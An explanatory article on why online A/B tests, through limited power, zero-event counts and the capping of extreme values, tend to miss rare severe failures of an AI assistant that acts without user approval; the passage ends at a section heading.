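# Why online controlled experiments underweight rare, severe failures of autonomous actions

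## What does an A/B test measure, and how does it decide a launch?

An A/B test, or online controlled experiment, compares two versions of a product on users assigned to them at random. Software companies use these tests to decide which changes to release. Some users get the new version (the treatment arm), others keep the old one (the control arm), and after a fixed period, typically two weeks, the company compares how the two groups fared. Microsoft now runs 100,000 A/B tests a year, according to *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026).

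Many of these tests evaluate small changes, such as the shape of a button or an extra row of recommendations. But a company can run the same test on a change that lets an AI system delete files, send messages or spend money without asking first. Such a change may help users a little every day, while its worst failure may affect one user in a hundred thousand. Whether a test can give that failure enough weight depends on what the test measures and on the rule the company uses to decide whether to launch.

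### From two groups to one number

Platforms use a formula to assign users to the arms of a test. Microsoft's *Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation* describes a system that does this with a hash function (a formula whose output looks random) and a starting value called a seed. Users' traits don't influence the assignment, so both arms have nearly the same mix of heavy and light users, and of careful and careless ones. Any difference between the arms can then come only from the change being tested or from chance, and statistical methods are used to separate the two.

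The company wants to know the average treatment effect, which is the average outcome if every user had the new version minus the average outcome if every user had the old one. Nobody can observe both, since each user gets only one version. So the company estimates the effect with the difference in means, which is the average outcome in the treatment arm minus the average in the control arm. Almost everything else in the analysis helps the company interpret this estimate.

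*Statistical Challenges in Online Controlled Experiments* (Larsen, Stallrich and colleagues, 2022) uses a small web shop as an example. In one week, 5% of its visitors buy something, for $25 on average, so the average visitor spends $1.25. The standard deviation of spending per visitor, which measures how widely individuals vary around the average, is $6. Suppose the shop tests a new checkout page with 147,456 visitors in each arm, and visitors in the treatment arm, who see the new page, spend 6.25 cents more on average, a rise of 5%.

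The standard error measures how far a difference in means typically falls from the true effect by chance. With standard deviation σ and n users in each arm, it is √(σ²/n + σ²/n). For the shop, it is about 2.2 cents, so the observed difference of 6.25 cents is 2.8 standard errors above zero.

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this far from zero if the new page had no effect and every other assumption behind the calculation held. Here it is about 0.005. By convention, a result is "statistically significant" if its p-value is 0.05 or less, which in samples this large requires a difference at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) warns against reading the p-value as the probability that the change does nothing. It can't be that probability, because the calculation assumes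 that the change does nothing.

Vendors of testing software make this mistake too. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) quotes one vendor's documentation that equates a 90% significance threshold with a 10% error rate. The share of significant improvements that are false depends on how many of the tested ideas work. If one idea in ten helps, and tests use the usual significance threshold and power, the paper's formula implies that about 22% of significant improvements are false.

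A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. For the shop, it runs from about 1.9 to 10.6 cents, the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. If a company computes such intervals in many valid tests, about 95% of them will contain the true effect.

Power is the probability that a test finds a statistically significant effect when a real effect of a stated size exists. Companies usually aim for 80%, and a rule of thumb gives the number of users that each arm needs:

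n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

where δ is the smallest effect worth detecting. Put in σ = $6 and δ = 6.25 cents and out comes 147,456. The 16 works because it places the true effect 2.8 standard errors from zero. Estimates scatter around that point, and about one in five falls short of the 1.96 line, which leaves power of roughly 80%. The squares matter a good deal. Doubling the spread of the outcome quadruples the users required, and so does halving the effect.

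Even giant companies have too few users to detect some changes that matter to them. Larsen and colleagues rework the example for a firm with $50 billion in yearly revenue that cares about a change of 0.02%, or $10 million. To detect that change in a one-week test, the firm would need 9.2 billion visitors per arm.

Small tests can also overstate effects. In one published test with 919 visits, rounded page elements reportedly raised the click-through rate by 55%. Kohavi and colleagues calculate in their 2026 paper that detecting a 2% rise on that site would have taken over 500,000 users per arm. They repeated the comparison on three other websites, with roughly two to three million users each, and estimated effects of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them statistically significant.

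### Why companies prefer this to judgment

The case against relying on opinion is mostly a record of disappointment. More than half of the ideas that companies test fail to produce a meaningful improvement, Larsen and colleagues report, and in some domains the failure rate is 90% or higher. Spotify's *Beyond Winning* puts the share of winning experiments at about 12% in the two parts of the company that run some 80% of its tests. Somebody thought each of those changes was worth building. (Experts aren't hopeless, to be fair. Before the first results on rounded buttons came in, Kohavi's team polled 87 practitioners who had each worked on more than ten tests, and their median guess was a gain of 0.1%.)

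Comparing sales before and after a launch avoids relying on opinion, but the difference also reflects the season, rival products, press coverage and other launches. A shop that releases a new checkout page in late November will see spending rise whatever the page looks like. In a randomized test, these influences affect both arms alike, so they cancel when the company subtracts one arm's result from the other's.

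Even when two groups of users are compared at the same moment, chance must decide who goes in which group. The rounded-shapes study also compared two online ads, but Google's advertising system chose who saw which, favouring people likely to click. The split was meant to be even, but one ad was shown 65,495 times and the other 83,331. A difference in clicks could come from the ads or from their audiences, and there is no way to know which.

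An A/B test subtracts one arm's results from the other's, so any effect the two arms share cancels out. Microsoft once tested a minor tweak to its news page, and a configuration error removed the search box from both treatment and control. User satisfaction and engagement fell sharply, but the comparison between the arms showed no detectable change. The team found the problem only when it compared the test users with ordinary users outside the experiment.

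### Metrics and the launch rule

A platform may compute hundreds of metrics for one test, but many are only for debugging, and only a few are used to decide whether to launch. The metric that a change is meant to improve is called the overall evaluation criterion or, more plainly, the decision metric. Companies also call it a success metric. The launch decision also depends on guardrail metrics, which the change must not worsen.

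Schultzberg's *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics* describes an online grocer that adds an express checkout with a short list of ready-chosen items. The share of visits that end in a purchase should rise, so that is the decision metric. But people who buy from a short list may buy less, so the average purchase size is the guardrail. Other guardrails are unrelated to the feature being tested. Microsoft computes a core set of metrics, including guardrails, for every experiment in a product, so that a team working on one feature will notice if it damages another part of the product.

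The usual rule is to launch a change if the decision metric shows a significant gain and no guardrail metric shows a significant loss, though companies seldom spell out their rules. In *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) observe that the reasoning behind such decisions is rarely transparent and often varies from team to team. They also describe Spotify's rule, which is stricter. Spotify ships a change only if at least one success metric is significantly better, no metric is significantly worse, every guardrail metric passes a non-inferiority test, and no check on the experiment itself fails, such as whether the arms have the sizes the design called for. A non-inferiority test checks whether the change worsens a metric by less than a margin fixed beforehand.

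Spotify's teams commonly start with the simpler rule, which Schultzberg sums up as shipping when there is no evidence of harm. He says that almost all teams move to the stricter version within a year. Under either rule, guardrails often stop changes. By his figures, they trigger rollbacks in 42% of Spotify's experiments.

Other launch rules are more flexible. InfoQ (2021) describes Airbnb's system as escalating a change when a metric falls by a set percentage, and separately checking for statistically significant losses. *AgentX* (2026) describes an automated system for improving recommendations that blocks any change causing a severe guardrail loss. A moderate loss sends the change to review, where it can still go ahead if the gain is large enough.

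The main danger with a success metric is a false positive, which leads the company to ship something useless, but with a guardrail metric it is failing to detect a real loss and shipping something harmful. According to Spotify's documentation, the statistics should reflect this difference. The conventional 0.05 threshold limits false positives. Protection against missed harms has to come from the test's power, which depends on the size of the harm relative to the spread of the data.

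### An assistant that asks, and one that doesn't

An autonomous action is a step with effects outside the AI system that the system takes without a person approving it first. For example, an assistant takes an autonomous action when it deletes files without approval, but not when it only lists files to delete. A severe failure is an autonomous action that causes a loss much larger than the usual gain per user, and the loss is often irreversible.

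Suppose a user asks an assistant to clear the old drafts out of a project folder. One version of the assistant lists 300 files and waits for approval. The user skims the list, notices that one of the "drafts" is the only copy of a signed contract, and takes it off. This check takes perhaps half a minute every time, even though the list is usually fine. A second version deletes the 300 files without asking and reports that it has finished. On most days it is the better product because it saves the user that time, but when the contract is on the list, it deletes the only copy before anyone has checked.

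Asking the user before acting lets a person catch a mistake before it has consequences, though people who have seen the same prompt fifty times may approve it unread. Removing that check is the kind of change a product team would want to test, with the version that asks as the control arm and the version that acts without asking as the treatment arm.

The following example of such a test uses invented numbers, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. They are not estimates of how often any real product fails.

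A company offers a file-editing assistant and tests the version that acts without approval for two weeks, with 50,000 users in each arm. Its decision metric is the dollar value each user gets from the assistant, net of any losses. Excluding rare disasters, acting without approval raises this value by an average of $2 per user. The standard deviation of these everyday outcomes is $50 in both arms, because some users edit files all day and others hardly open the program. However, one treated user in 100,000, and no control user, loses $500,000 when the assistant overwrites something irreplaceable. The example generously assumes that the metric records this loss in full if it happens to a user in the test.

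Spread over all treated users, the rare loss costs $500,000 ÷ 100,000, or $5 each. The true effect of the change is therefore

$2 − $5 = −$3 per user.

If the new version launches to 10 million users, they gain about $2 each, or $20 million in total. But about 100 of them also lose $500,000 each, or about $50 million in total. The launch causes a net loss of roughly $30 million, even though nearly every user is slightly better off.

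A company that knew these figures and cared about the total would keep the approval step. This company doesn't know them, so it has to decide from two weeks of data on 100,000 people, using a decision metric, some guardrails and the usual launch rule.

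## How many users does it take to detect a rise in a rare harm?

The file-editing assistant causes one severe failure per 100,000 users, so its test, with 50,000 users in the treatment arm, will produce half a failure on average. The company could add a guardrail metric that counts the users who had a severe failure, regardless of how much each one lost. But the guardrail will stop a launch only if the test has enough power to detect the harm.

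### The sample size for a yes/no outcome

The rule of thumb from the web shop, n ≈ 16σ²/δ², also works here once σ is known. Each user scores 1 if they suffered a severe failure and 0 if they didn't. If a fraction p of users score 1, the average score is p and the variance σ² is p(1 − p). If the failure rate is p₀ in the control arm and p₁ in the treatment arm, and p̄ is the midpoint between them, the standard error of the difference is √(2p̄(1 − p̄)/n).

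As before, 80% power requires a true difference of 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for significance plus 0.84 for power). Setting p₁ − p₀ equal to that and solving for n gives the formula that Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, present as the standard one:

n = 2p̄(1 − p̄)(1.96 + 0.84)² / (p₁ − p₀)²

For a rare harm, 1 − p̄ is almost exactly 1, so n ≈ 15.7p̄/(p₁ − p₀)². If a harm that affects 1 user in 100,000 becomes twice as common, p̄ is 0.000015, the difference p₁ − p₀ is 0.00001, and each arm needs about 2.35 million users. The table gives this case and others, all for 80% power at the two-sided 5% level.

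| Rate in the control arm | Rise to detect | Users per arm | Expected events, both arms together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% (doubling) | 235,000 | 71 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100% (doubling) | 2.35 million | 71 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100% (doubling) | 23.5 million | 71 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% | 7.85 million | 196 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20% | 43 million | 950 |

Tests of common outcomes need far fewer users. In simulations of a newsletter experiment, *Monte Carlo Power Analysis for Small-System A/B Trials* (2026) finds that 300 to 400 users per condition are enough to detect a 50% rise in the odds of engagement. Detecting the same relative rise in a harm that affects 1 user in 100,000 takes roughly 20,000 times as many users.

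### Why a rare event carries so little information

Najmi (2016), in *Variance and significance in large-scale online services*, explains how a company like Google can be "data-rich but information-poor". His argument uses the coefficient of variation, c, which is the standard deviation of an outcome divided by its average. If f is the change a company wants to detect, as a fraction of the average, the required sample is

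n > K·c²/f²

where K depends only on the significance level and the power (it is 15.7 for the levels used here). For a yes/no event with probability p, the coefficient of variation is √((1 − p)/p), which grows as the event gets rarer.

Najmi compares the heights of American women, which have a coefficient of variation of 0.047, with comments on a news site, where 5% of sessions include a comment and the coefficient is 4.36. The same calculation gives about 316 for a failure that affects 1 user in 100,000. The required sample size grows with the square of this coefficient, so detecting a given percentage change in the failure rate takes about 5,300 times as many observations as detecting the same percentage change in the comment rate.

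(His formula assumes that outcomes vary equally in both arms. That's fine for the 1% or 2% changes he has in mind, but when a rare harm doubles, its variance doubles too. The formula would give 1.57 million users per arm where the table has 2.35 million.)

Suppose the company is trying to decide whether 1 or 2 in 100,000 users suffer a failure over two weeks. A user who gets through the two weeks without a failure shifts the odds towards the lower rate by about one part in 100,000. A user who suffers a failure doubles the odds in favour of the higher rate. Nearly all the information therefore comes from the few users who suffer a failure.

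So it makes sense to plan such a test by the number of failures it will contain. Multiply the users per arm by the two failure rates, add the results, and the base rate drops out. If the harm becomes r times as common, the expected number of events in both arms together is about

7.85 × ((r + 1)/(r − 1))²

Detecting a doubling in the rate of harm takes about 71 events, roughly 24 in the control arm and 47 in the treatment arm. That number is the same whether the harm starts at 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, but the rarer the harm, the more users the company must test to collect 71 events.

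Medical statisticians are used to thinking in terms of events. *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) mentions a sample-size formula for survival studies that gives the number of events required rather than the number of patients. The trial-planning program *artbin* reports both. In one of its examples, a treatment halves the rate of a bad outcome from 10% to 5%, and a trial with 90% power needs 1,164 patients and about 87 events. At the same power, detecting a twofold difference in a harm as rare as 1 in 100,000 would require about 95 events but millions of people.

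A test can detect the harm only if it occurs during the experiment. To have a good chance of noticing that severe failures have doubled, the company must include enough users that 47 such failures are expected among those who get the new version.

### What a test with no failures leaves open

The count will often be zero. In the assistant's test, there is about a 61% chance that none of the 50,000 treated users suffers a severe failure, and a product team might take a count of zero as good news.

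Surgeons had the same problem in the 1990s, when keyhole surgery was spreading and some of them claimed no deaths or complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them of a formula now known as the rule of three. If an event has not occurred among n patients, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n, provided n is above 30.

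The rule follows from the chance that n users all avoid a failure. If each user independently has a probability p of experiencing one, that chance is (1 − p)ⁿ. It falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is very nearly 3. If p is any higher, the chance of seeing no failures is below 5%.

For 50,000 users, the upper limit is 6 in 100,000, or six times the assistant's true failure rate. Losses of $500,000 cancel an everyday gain of $2 if they occur at a rate of 1 in 250,000. To bring the upper limit down to that rate, the company would need 750,000 treated users with no failures.

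The limit looks worse at the scale of a whole service. Suppose a test covers a million autonomous actions with no severe failures. Under the rule, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per million. If the service performs 100 million actions a day, that would be up to 300 severe failures daily. To show that failures occur no more than once a day, the company would have to observe 300 million actions without one, which is three days of the service's entire traffic.

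An upper limit isn't an estimate, though. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that using such limits out of caution may backfire when the numbers go into later decisions. If a new font is tested on 50,000 users and deletes nobody's files, the rule gives it the same limit of 6 in 100,000. Nobody would reject the font on that basis, because everyone knows that fonts don't delete files. The article recommends combining the zero with whatever else is known, expressed as an explicit starting probability (a prior). Less is known beforehand about an assistant that can delete files and has only just begun to do so unasked, so the starting probability will depend heavily on who chooses it.

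### Counting failures in the assistant's test

Even when some failures occur, there may be too few for the formulas above. Those formulas assume that chance differences between the arms follow a bell curve, which works for dozens of events but not for a handful. Kohavi and colleagues consider Fisher's exact test more appropriate for small counts because it directly calculates the probability of each possible split of the failures between the arms.

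With equal arms and a very rare event, the exact test amounts to tossing a coin. If the new version makes no difference, each failure is as likely to land in one arm as in the other. The probability that k failures all land in the same arm is 2 × (1/2)ᵏ. Four failures against none gives 0.125 and five gives 0.0625, neither of them significant. Six gives 0.031, which is. (The bell-curve calculation would have called four against none significant, with a p-value of 0.046.)

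If the control arm has no failures, the company needs six in the treatment arm to detect a rise, but it expects an average of only 0.5. The probability of six or more is about 1 in 70,000. Raising that probability to 80% takes a treatment arm large enough to average 7.9 failures. That is about 790,000 users per arm, roughly 16 times the size of the test.

That number would be higher if the version that asks first also caused occasional disasters, which could happen when people approve its lists without reading them. If the rates were 1 in 100,000 with approval and 2 in 100,000 without, the new version would do the same amount of extra harm, but each arm would need the 2.35 million users shown in the table.

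The company could run the test for longer. If failures kept arriving at the same rate, the original 100,000 users would produce enough of them in about 32 weeks. But typical tests last between three days and three months, according to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects the practices of large platforms.

A better option is to enlarge only the control arm. Zhou and colleagues point out that control users are usually easy to add, since they keep the product they have. If the company compares its 50,000 treated users with the assistant's other 9.95 million users, and none of the control users suffers a severe failure, then a single failure among the treated users is statistically significant. If the treatment had no effect, a lone failure would occur in the treated group only once in 200 times. With a control group that large, about 161,000 treated users are enough for 80%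 power.

This works only if the control group has almost no failures and the company records failures equally well in both groups. Suppose the approval version causes one failure per million users. The control group then has about ten failures. If one treated user also has a failure, the chance that at least one of the eleven would fall in the treated group by luck is 5.4%, so a single treated failure is no longer significant. No choice of control group helps in the 61% of tests in which no treated user has a failure.

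### Do the largest platforms have enough users?

Some companies do have samples this large. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) reports that tests of Microsoft's search engine Bing typically ran for a week with about 20 million users on average. If the assistant's two-week test had that many, split evenly, the treatment arm would contain about 100 severe failures and the control arm none, a difference that would be clear without a statistical test. A company of this size could therefore detect a harm of 1 in 100,000. According to the table, 10 million users per arm would also be enough to detect a 50% rise in an existing harm of that frequency, but not a 20% rise or a doubling from 1 in a million.

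Individual tests can be much smaller than the average of 20 million. In Bing tests, anywhere from 100,000 to millions of users see each version, and sometimes tens of millions do, according to slides by Microsoft's Dmitriev (2016). *Family learning* (2017) calls it a misconception that tests on internet-scale data always have high power. It notes that companies prefer to involve as few users as possible in each experiment, but also want enough power to examine subgroups.

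Many changes reach only part of the user base. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, report that 60% of experiments at LinkedIn affected less than 10% of active users, for instance because a change applied only to people with an old version of the app. LinkedIn also releases each new feature in steps, beginning with a small percentage of users, which limits the damage if something goes wrong but is less effective at revealing a rare risk. A 1% step on a service with 10 million users puts 100,000 people on the new version, and together they would suffer an average of half a severe failure in one week.

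The company must also record the failure. If its logs capture one failure in ten, it needs ten times as many users, or 7.9 million per arm for the assistant. The effects of low feature use and incomplete logging multiply. In a test with 10 million users per arm, if only a tenth of them ever use the file-editing feature and the logs capture half of the severe failures, the treatment arm has an average of five recorded failures. Together, these two shortfalls reduce the power of the exact test from practically 100% to 38%.

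The largest platforms have enough users to detect a rise in harms that occur at a rate of around 1 in 100,000, provided that the feature reaches most of their users, the logs capture the failure, and the harm isn't one that matters mainly within a small group. A company with a few hundred thousand users has too few, however well it designs the test.

### Why counting actions helps less than it seems

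Counting actions instead of users doesn't make the rise easier to detect, because it doesn't add any failures. If each of the 50,000 treated users has the assistant take 20 actions in two weeks, the arm contains a million actions but still only half a severe failure on average. A million is more than the 790,000 observations the exact test requires, but it isn't enough here, because one failure per 100,000 users becomes one per 2 million actions.

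Counting actions does add information when the same user can suffer several failures, but less than their number suggests if those failures have a common cause. *Applying the Delta method in metric analytics* (2018), a paper from Microsoft, gives the formula for a simple case in which every user takes m actions. Compared with independent actions, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of

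1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between users. If ρ is 0, one user's actions are no more alike than those of strangers, and a million actions count as a million observations. If ρ is 1, all of a user's actions turn out the same way, so a million actions from 50,000 people count as 50,000. Even with ρ at 0.1, the factor is 2.9 and the million shrinks to about 345,000.

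The rule of three gave a limit of 300 severe failures a day, assuming a million independent actions. If the assistant either handles a user's files correctly every time or ruins them every time, the record without failures covers only 50,000 independent cases, and the limit rises to 6,000 a day.

Users take different numbers of actions, and *Applying the Delta method in metric analytics* calls the simple formula's assumptions unrealistic. The paper recommends the delta method, an approximation that works from each user's total. In its simulation, wrongly treating all observations as independent gave a standard error of 0.0052 instead of the true 0.0090. Zhou and colleagues apply the same method to planning. For one real experiment on 10% of daily traffic, the standard formula gave a duration of one week, and the corrected formula gave four weeks.

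With rare failures, this mistake can also create false alarms. Suppose the assistant misreads how one treated user has organized a folder and overwrites files in it on six separate days, while nobody else in either arm has any trouble. Counting actions gives six failures to none, with a p-value of 0.031. But a single random assignment put all six failures in the treatment arm, so the test should count users instead, which gives one to none and a p-value of 1.

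## What happens to very large losses when results are averaged and capped?

The assistant's decision metric is in dollars rather than a count of failures, so a single $500,000 loss cancels 250,000 everyday gains of $2. The average includes such a loss only if it happens to someone in the test. Even when one occurs in the treatment arm, it makes the result so uncertain that the harm is rarely statistically significant.

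### The average in the worked example

The difference in means is unbiased, so if the company repeated its test many times with fresh users, the estimates would average −$3, the true effect. But no single test comes out near −$3. Each severe loss lowers the treatment arm's average by $10 ($500,000 ÷ 50,000), so the estimate is about +$2 with no severe losses, −$8 with one and −$18 with two.

| Severe losses in the treatment arm | Share of tests | Estimated effect per user | Standard error | Estimate ÷ standard error |
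|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | +$2 | $0.32 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 30% | −$8 | $10 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 7.6% | −$18 | $14 | −1.3 |
| 3 | 1.3% | −$28 | $17 | −1.6 |
| 4 | 0.16% | −$38 | $20 | −1.9 |
| 5 or more | 0.02% | −$48 or lower | $22 or more | −2.1 or lower |

Most tests overstate the effect by $5, and the rest understate it by at least as much. A company runs the test once, so it will probably get the result in the first row, a gain of $2 that is more than six standard errors from zero.

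One enormous loss isn't statistically significant because the standard error is calculated from the same data as the average, so the loss inflates both. With one loss, the shift in the average and the standard error are both about $10, and a bigger loss would raise them together. If the assistant had destroyed $500 million of property, the estimate would be −$9,998 with a standard error of $10,000. It takes about five losses to move the estimate more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, and only about one test in 6,000 has that many.

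The company won't launch in any of the other cases, because one loss is enough to remove the statistically significant gain that the usual rule requires. It therefore launches the harmful version in about 61% of tests and holds it back in 39%, almost always without significant evidence of harm.

To have 80% power to detect the harm in dollars, the company needs a much larger test. The rare losses raise the variance in the treatment arm from 2,500 to about 2.5 million, so the standard deviation there is about $1,580 instead of $50. With each arm's own variance, the sample-size formula becomes

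n ≈ 7.85 × (σ²_T + σ²_C) / δ²

where T and C stand for treatment and control. For a true effect of −$3, it gives about 2.2 million users per arm. The exact test on counts needed only 790,000, because it had to show only that the new version causes severe failures. The dollar comparison has to show that they cost more than the everyday gains are worth.

### Skewed data and false gains

The significance test behind these figures is a t-test. If a change has no effect, 2.5% of tests should show a false gain and 2.5% a false loss.

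Skewed data can upset that balance. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025) show this in *Beyond Normality*, using data on how many videos people publish on an online platform. They drew two groups, one five times as large as the other, from the same data, so any significant difference between them was false. With 9,000 users in all, about 5% of the tests showed a false gain and 1.2% a false loss. The total is close enough to 5% that a company checking only the overall error rate might not notice a problem.

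The assistant's losses skew the treatment arm far more than this. Suppose each severe failure cost $200,000 instead of $500,000. The average cost would be $2 per treated user, which would exactly cancel the everyday gain and make the true effect zero. But 61% of tests would contain no failure, and nearly all of those would show a significant gain, so the rate of false gains would be 61% instead of 2.5%.

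Gong and colleagues derive a formula for how many users a t-test needs before each of the two error rates comes within a chosen distance of 2.5%. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the formula gives about 14 million users in total for this version of the example. They report that some metrics on real platforms, such as the number of fans following a streamer, can require hundreds of millions.

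They also offer a correction for smaller samples, which adjusts the p-value for skewness and heavy tails in the data. For published videos, it brought both error rates within one percentage point of 2.5% at about 18,000 users, roughly half the number their formula requires for the ordinary test. The correction can't help the assistant's company in the most likely case, where the sample contains no severe loss, because such a sample has almost no skew to correct.

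### Why companies cap extreme values

An outcome is heavy-tailed if its rare extreme values account for much of its average or variance. Spending is a common example. *Measuring Average Treatment Effect from Heavy-tailed Data* (Wang and Burke, 2019) describes two weeks of data on ten million eBay customers. Of those who bought anything, 89% spent less than $200, but the top 1% spent from $1,250 to a couple of hundred thousand dollars and accounted for 28% of the total. When Wang and Burke compared random groups of two million customers who had all had the same experience, average spending differed so much by chance that eBay could reliably detect only changes of about 7.5% or more, which is far larger than the effect of most product changes.

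Some extreme values come from bots, which can click thousands of times a day, or from errors, such as a misplaced decimal point that turns a $50 purchase into a $5,000 one. If a logging error credited one of the assistant's control users with $500,000, the estimated effect would be −$8, the same as if a treated user had lost that amount. Any rule that escalates a change when a metric falls by a set percentage would then raise a false alarm.

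Errors like that also hide real improvements. Suppose the new version caused no severe failures, but faulty logs added $500,000 to the records of one user in 100,000 in both arms. The company would need about 9.8 million users per arm to detect the $2 gain with 80% power, compared with about 9,800 without the faulty records. A thousandfold difference gives a team good reason to deal with its outliers.

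The usual remedy is capping, or winsorizing, which replaces values beyond a chosen limit by the limit itself. To cap the assistant's results, the company would:

1. put the outcomes of all 100,000 users in order, from the largest loss to the largest gain;
2. choose a percentile, say the 0.1th, so that the 100 lowest outcomes lie below it;
3. raise those 100 outcomes to the value at that percentile;
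4. calculate the difference in means and its standard error as usual.

Both arms of an experiment should share one cap. Wang and Burke simulated 500 tests of changes that had no effect, using a significance threshold of 0.1, so they could expect about 50 false positives. They got 79 when they capped each arm at its own 99th percentile and 46 when they used a common cap.

They capped only the top of the range, because spending can't be negative. The assistant's metric includes losses, so a company that capped only large gains would leave the $500,000 loss in the average. Capping large losses too removes nearly all of its effect. If everyday outcomes follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of $50, a cap at the 0.1th percentile is about −$155. The $500,000 loss then counts as a $155 loss, which lowers the treatment arm's average by a third of a cent instead of $10. The estimate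 returns to about +$2, with a standard error of about 32 cents.

A lighter cap wouldn't necessarily preserve the loss. Pokharna, Jeunen and colleagues (2026), in *Variance Reduction for Heavy-Tailed Monetization Metrics in Ranking Experiments via Post-Stratification*, describe a very light cap at ShareChat, an Indian social media company. It applies only beyond the 99.999th percentile, typically to fewer than five users per test, as a safeguard against data errors and freak events. But the assistant fails for one user in 100,000, the same share that this cap affects, so an equally light cap on losses could still remove the only severe failure in the test.

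### How capping can improve an estimate and worsen the decision

Capping changes the quantity that the company estimates. The resulting bias is the average amount by which losses exceed the cap in the treatment arm, minus the same average in the control arm. If large losses are equally common in both arms, the two averages cancel. In the assistant's test, only treated users have such losses, so the bias is nearly the full $5 per user that these losses cost on average. The capped comparison estimates an effect of +$2 per user when the true effect is −$3, and adding users makes the estimate more precise without reducing the bias.

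In return, capping lowers the variance. Statisticians often weigh bias against variance using the mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth, which equals the squared bias plus the variance. Over many repetitions of the assistant's test, the two methods compare as follows.

| | Bias | Variance | Mean squared error | Chance of launching the harmful version |
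|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncapped | $0 | 50.1 | 50.1 | 61% |
| Capped at the 0.1th percentile | +$5 | 0.1 | 25.1 | nearly 100% |

Capping halves the mean squared error, but the capped estimate has the wrong sign in practically every test. This matters because companies choose caps by mean squared error. In simulations, Wang and Burke found that the percentile cap that minimizes this error affects fewer users when the test is larger or the true effect is bigger. A bigger effect tends to put more real information in the tail.

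Amazon's supply-chain experiments show a similar conflict in real data. In *Towards Optimal Estimators for Randomized Control Trials*, Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026) compared 28 ways of analysing 556 trials, using four estimation methods, each with seven levels of capping. Since nobody knew the true effects, they split each trial's data, estimated the effect from one part and checked it against the plain difference in means on the rest. A regression method with 0.5% capping had the smallest mean squared error. But for launch decisions, the uncapped difference in means did best, as measured by the money lost from launching bad changes and rejecting good ones.

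Those trials didn't test rare disasters, and the plain difference in means is a noisy proxy for the true effect. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that a more precise estimate must lead to better launches. *Separate versus Pooled Winsorization in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) argues more broadly that the wide use of capping doesn't show that it improves accuracy. Analysts also have to check whether capping preserves the treatment effect.

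How much of an effect a cap removes depends on where in the distribution the effect falls. *On the Benefit of Blocking for Online Experiments with Skewed Data*, by Zaidi, Reimherr and colleagues at Meta (2026), reports that if a change raises everyone's outcome by the same percentage, the share of the effect that a cap removes is roughly the share of the total outcome that comes from values above the cap. The paper also describes a simulation in which the top 1% of users held 40% of the total and a change helped only the tenth of users with the largest values. Capping every user's value at the same limit removed 56% of the effect, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 68% of the time.

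Sorting users into 20 groups by size before the test and capping within each group gave better results. It removed only 16% of the effect and restored the intervals' coverage to 95%. But this method works because large users have large outcomes both before and during the test. A disaster caused by the assistant could happen to a user in any of the 20 groups and would be an outlier in all of them, so it would still be capped.

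### Trimming, logarithms and weights

Capping has several relatives, and they also replace the average effect over all users with something else.

| Method | What it estimates | What a $500,000 loss counts for |
|---|---|---|
| Trimming 0.1% at each end | The effect on the average of the middle 99.8% of outcomes | Nothing, because the user drops out |
| Median | The effect on the middle outcome | The same as any other outcome below the middle |
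| Logarithm of each user's loss | The effect on the average logarithm | About 3.3 times as much as a $50 loss |
| Huber regression | The effect on a typical value, usually between the median and the mean | A limited amount, however large the loss |
| Weighting by variance | An average effect that gives steady users more say | $500,000 times the user's weight |

Charette and Boudreault (2025), in *Improving Sensitivity in A/B Tests*, argue for trimming at Shopify, which sells software for online shops. In some of their tests, a million users weren't enough for the bell curve to be a good approximation, and they find that removing even 0.1% of users can drastically reduce the sample a test needs. A trimmed average may also describe the typical user better. They acknowledge that if a change affects the tails differently from the rest, trimming may lead a company to launch something that doesn't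 benefit its most valuable users. But they think that in most cases the choice is between learning about the majority and learning nothing.

For a new checkout page, that's a reasonable trade. For the assistant, the majority was never in doubt, since nearly everyone gains a little.

Taking the logarithm of each user's value keeps every user in the average but shrinks the differences between them. Pokharna and colleagues decided against using logarithms of spending at ShareChat, partly because the result can have the opposite sign from the result in money. The same could happen with losses. A change that spares a thousand users a $50 loss each and costs one user $500,000 looks like a large improvement on the logarithmic scale, although total losses rise by $450,000.

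Wang and Burke object that capping gives a customer who spends a million dollars the same weight as one who spends a thousand, even though both are genuine. They prefer Huber regression, which treats small deviations as an ordinary average does and limits the influence of large ones. Huber regression has a version of the same problem, because the limit that makes it stable also keeps a single disaster from outweighing thousands of small gains.

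Weighting changes how much each user counts and leaves the outcomes unchanged. In *Variance-Weighted Estimators to Improve Sensitivity in Online Experiments*, Liou and Taylor (2020) gave more weight to Facebook users whose time on the site varied less from day to day in the month before a test. Across 100 tests, this reduced the variance by 17% on average, and the weighted estimates stayed within 2% of the unweighted ones. They warn that the method introduces bias if steady users respond differently from erratic ones.

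Zaidi and colleagues simulated a severe case of this, with the effect confined to the largest and most variable tenth of users. Weighting by variance missed 99.9% of the effect, yet the standard error was tiny. For the assistant, the danger depends on which users suffer the failures. The weights come from behaviour before the test, so a steady user who loses $500,000 keeps a high weight. Someone who reorganizes an entire archive twice a year and otherwise hardly opens the program would get a much lower weight, and may be the person whose files are at risk.

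### Adjusting for what users did before

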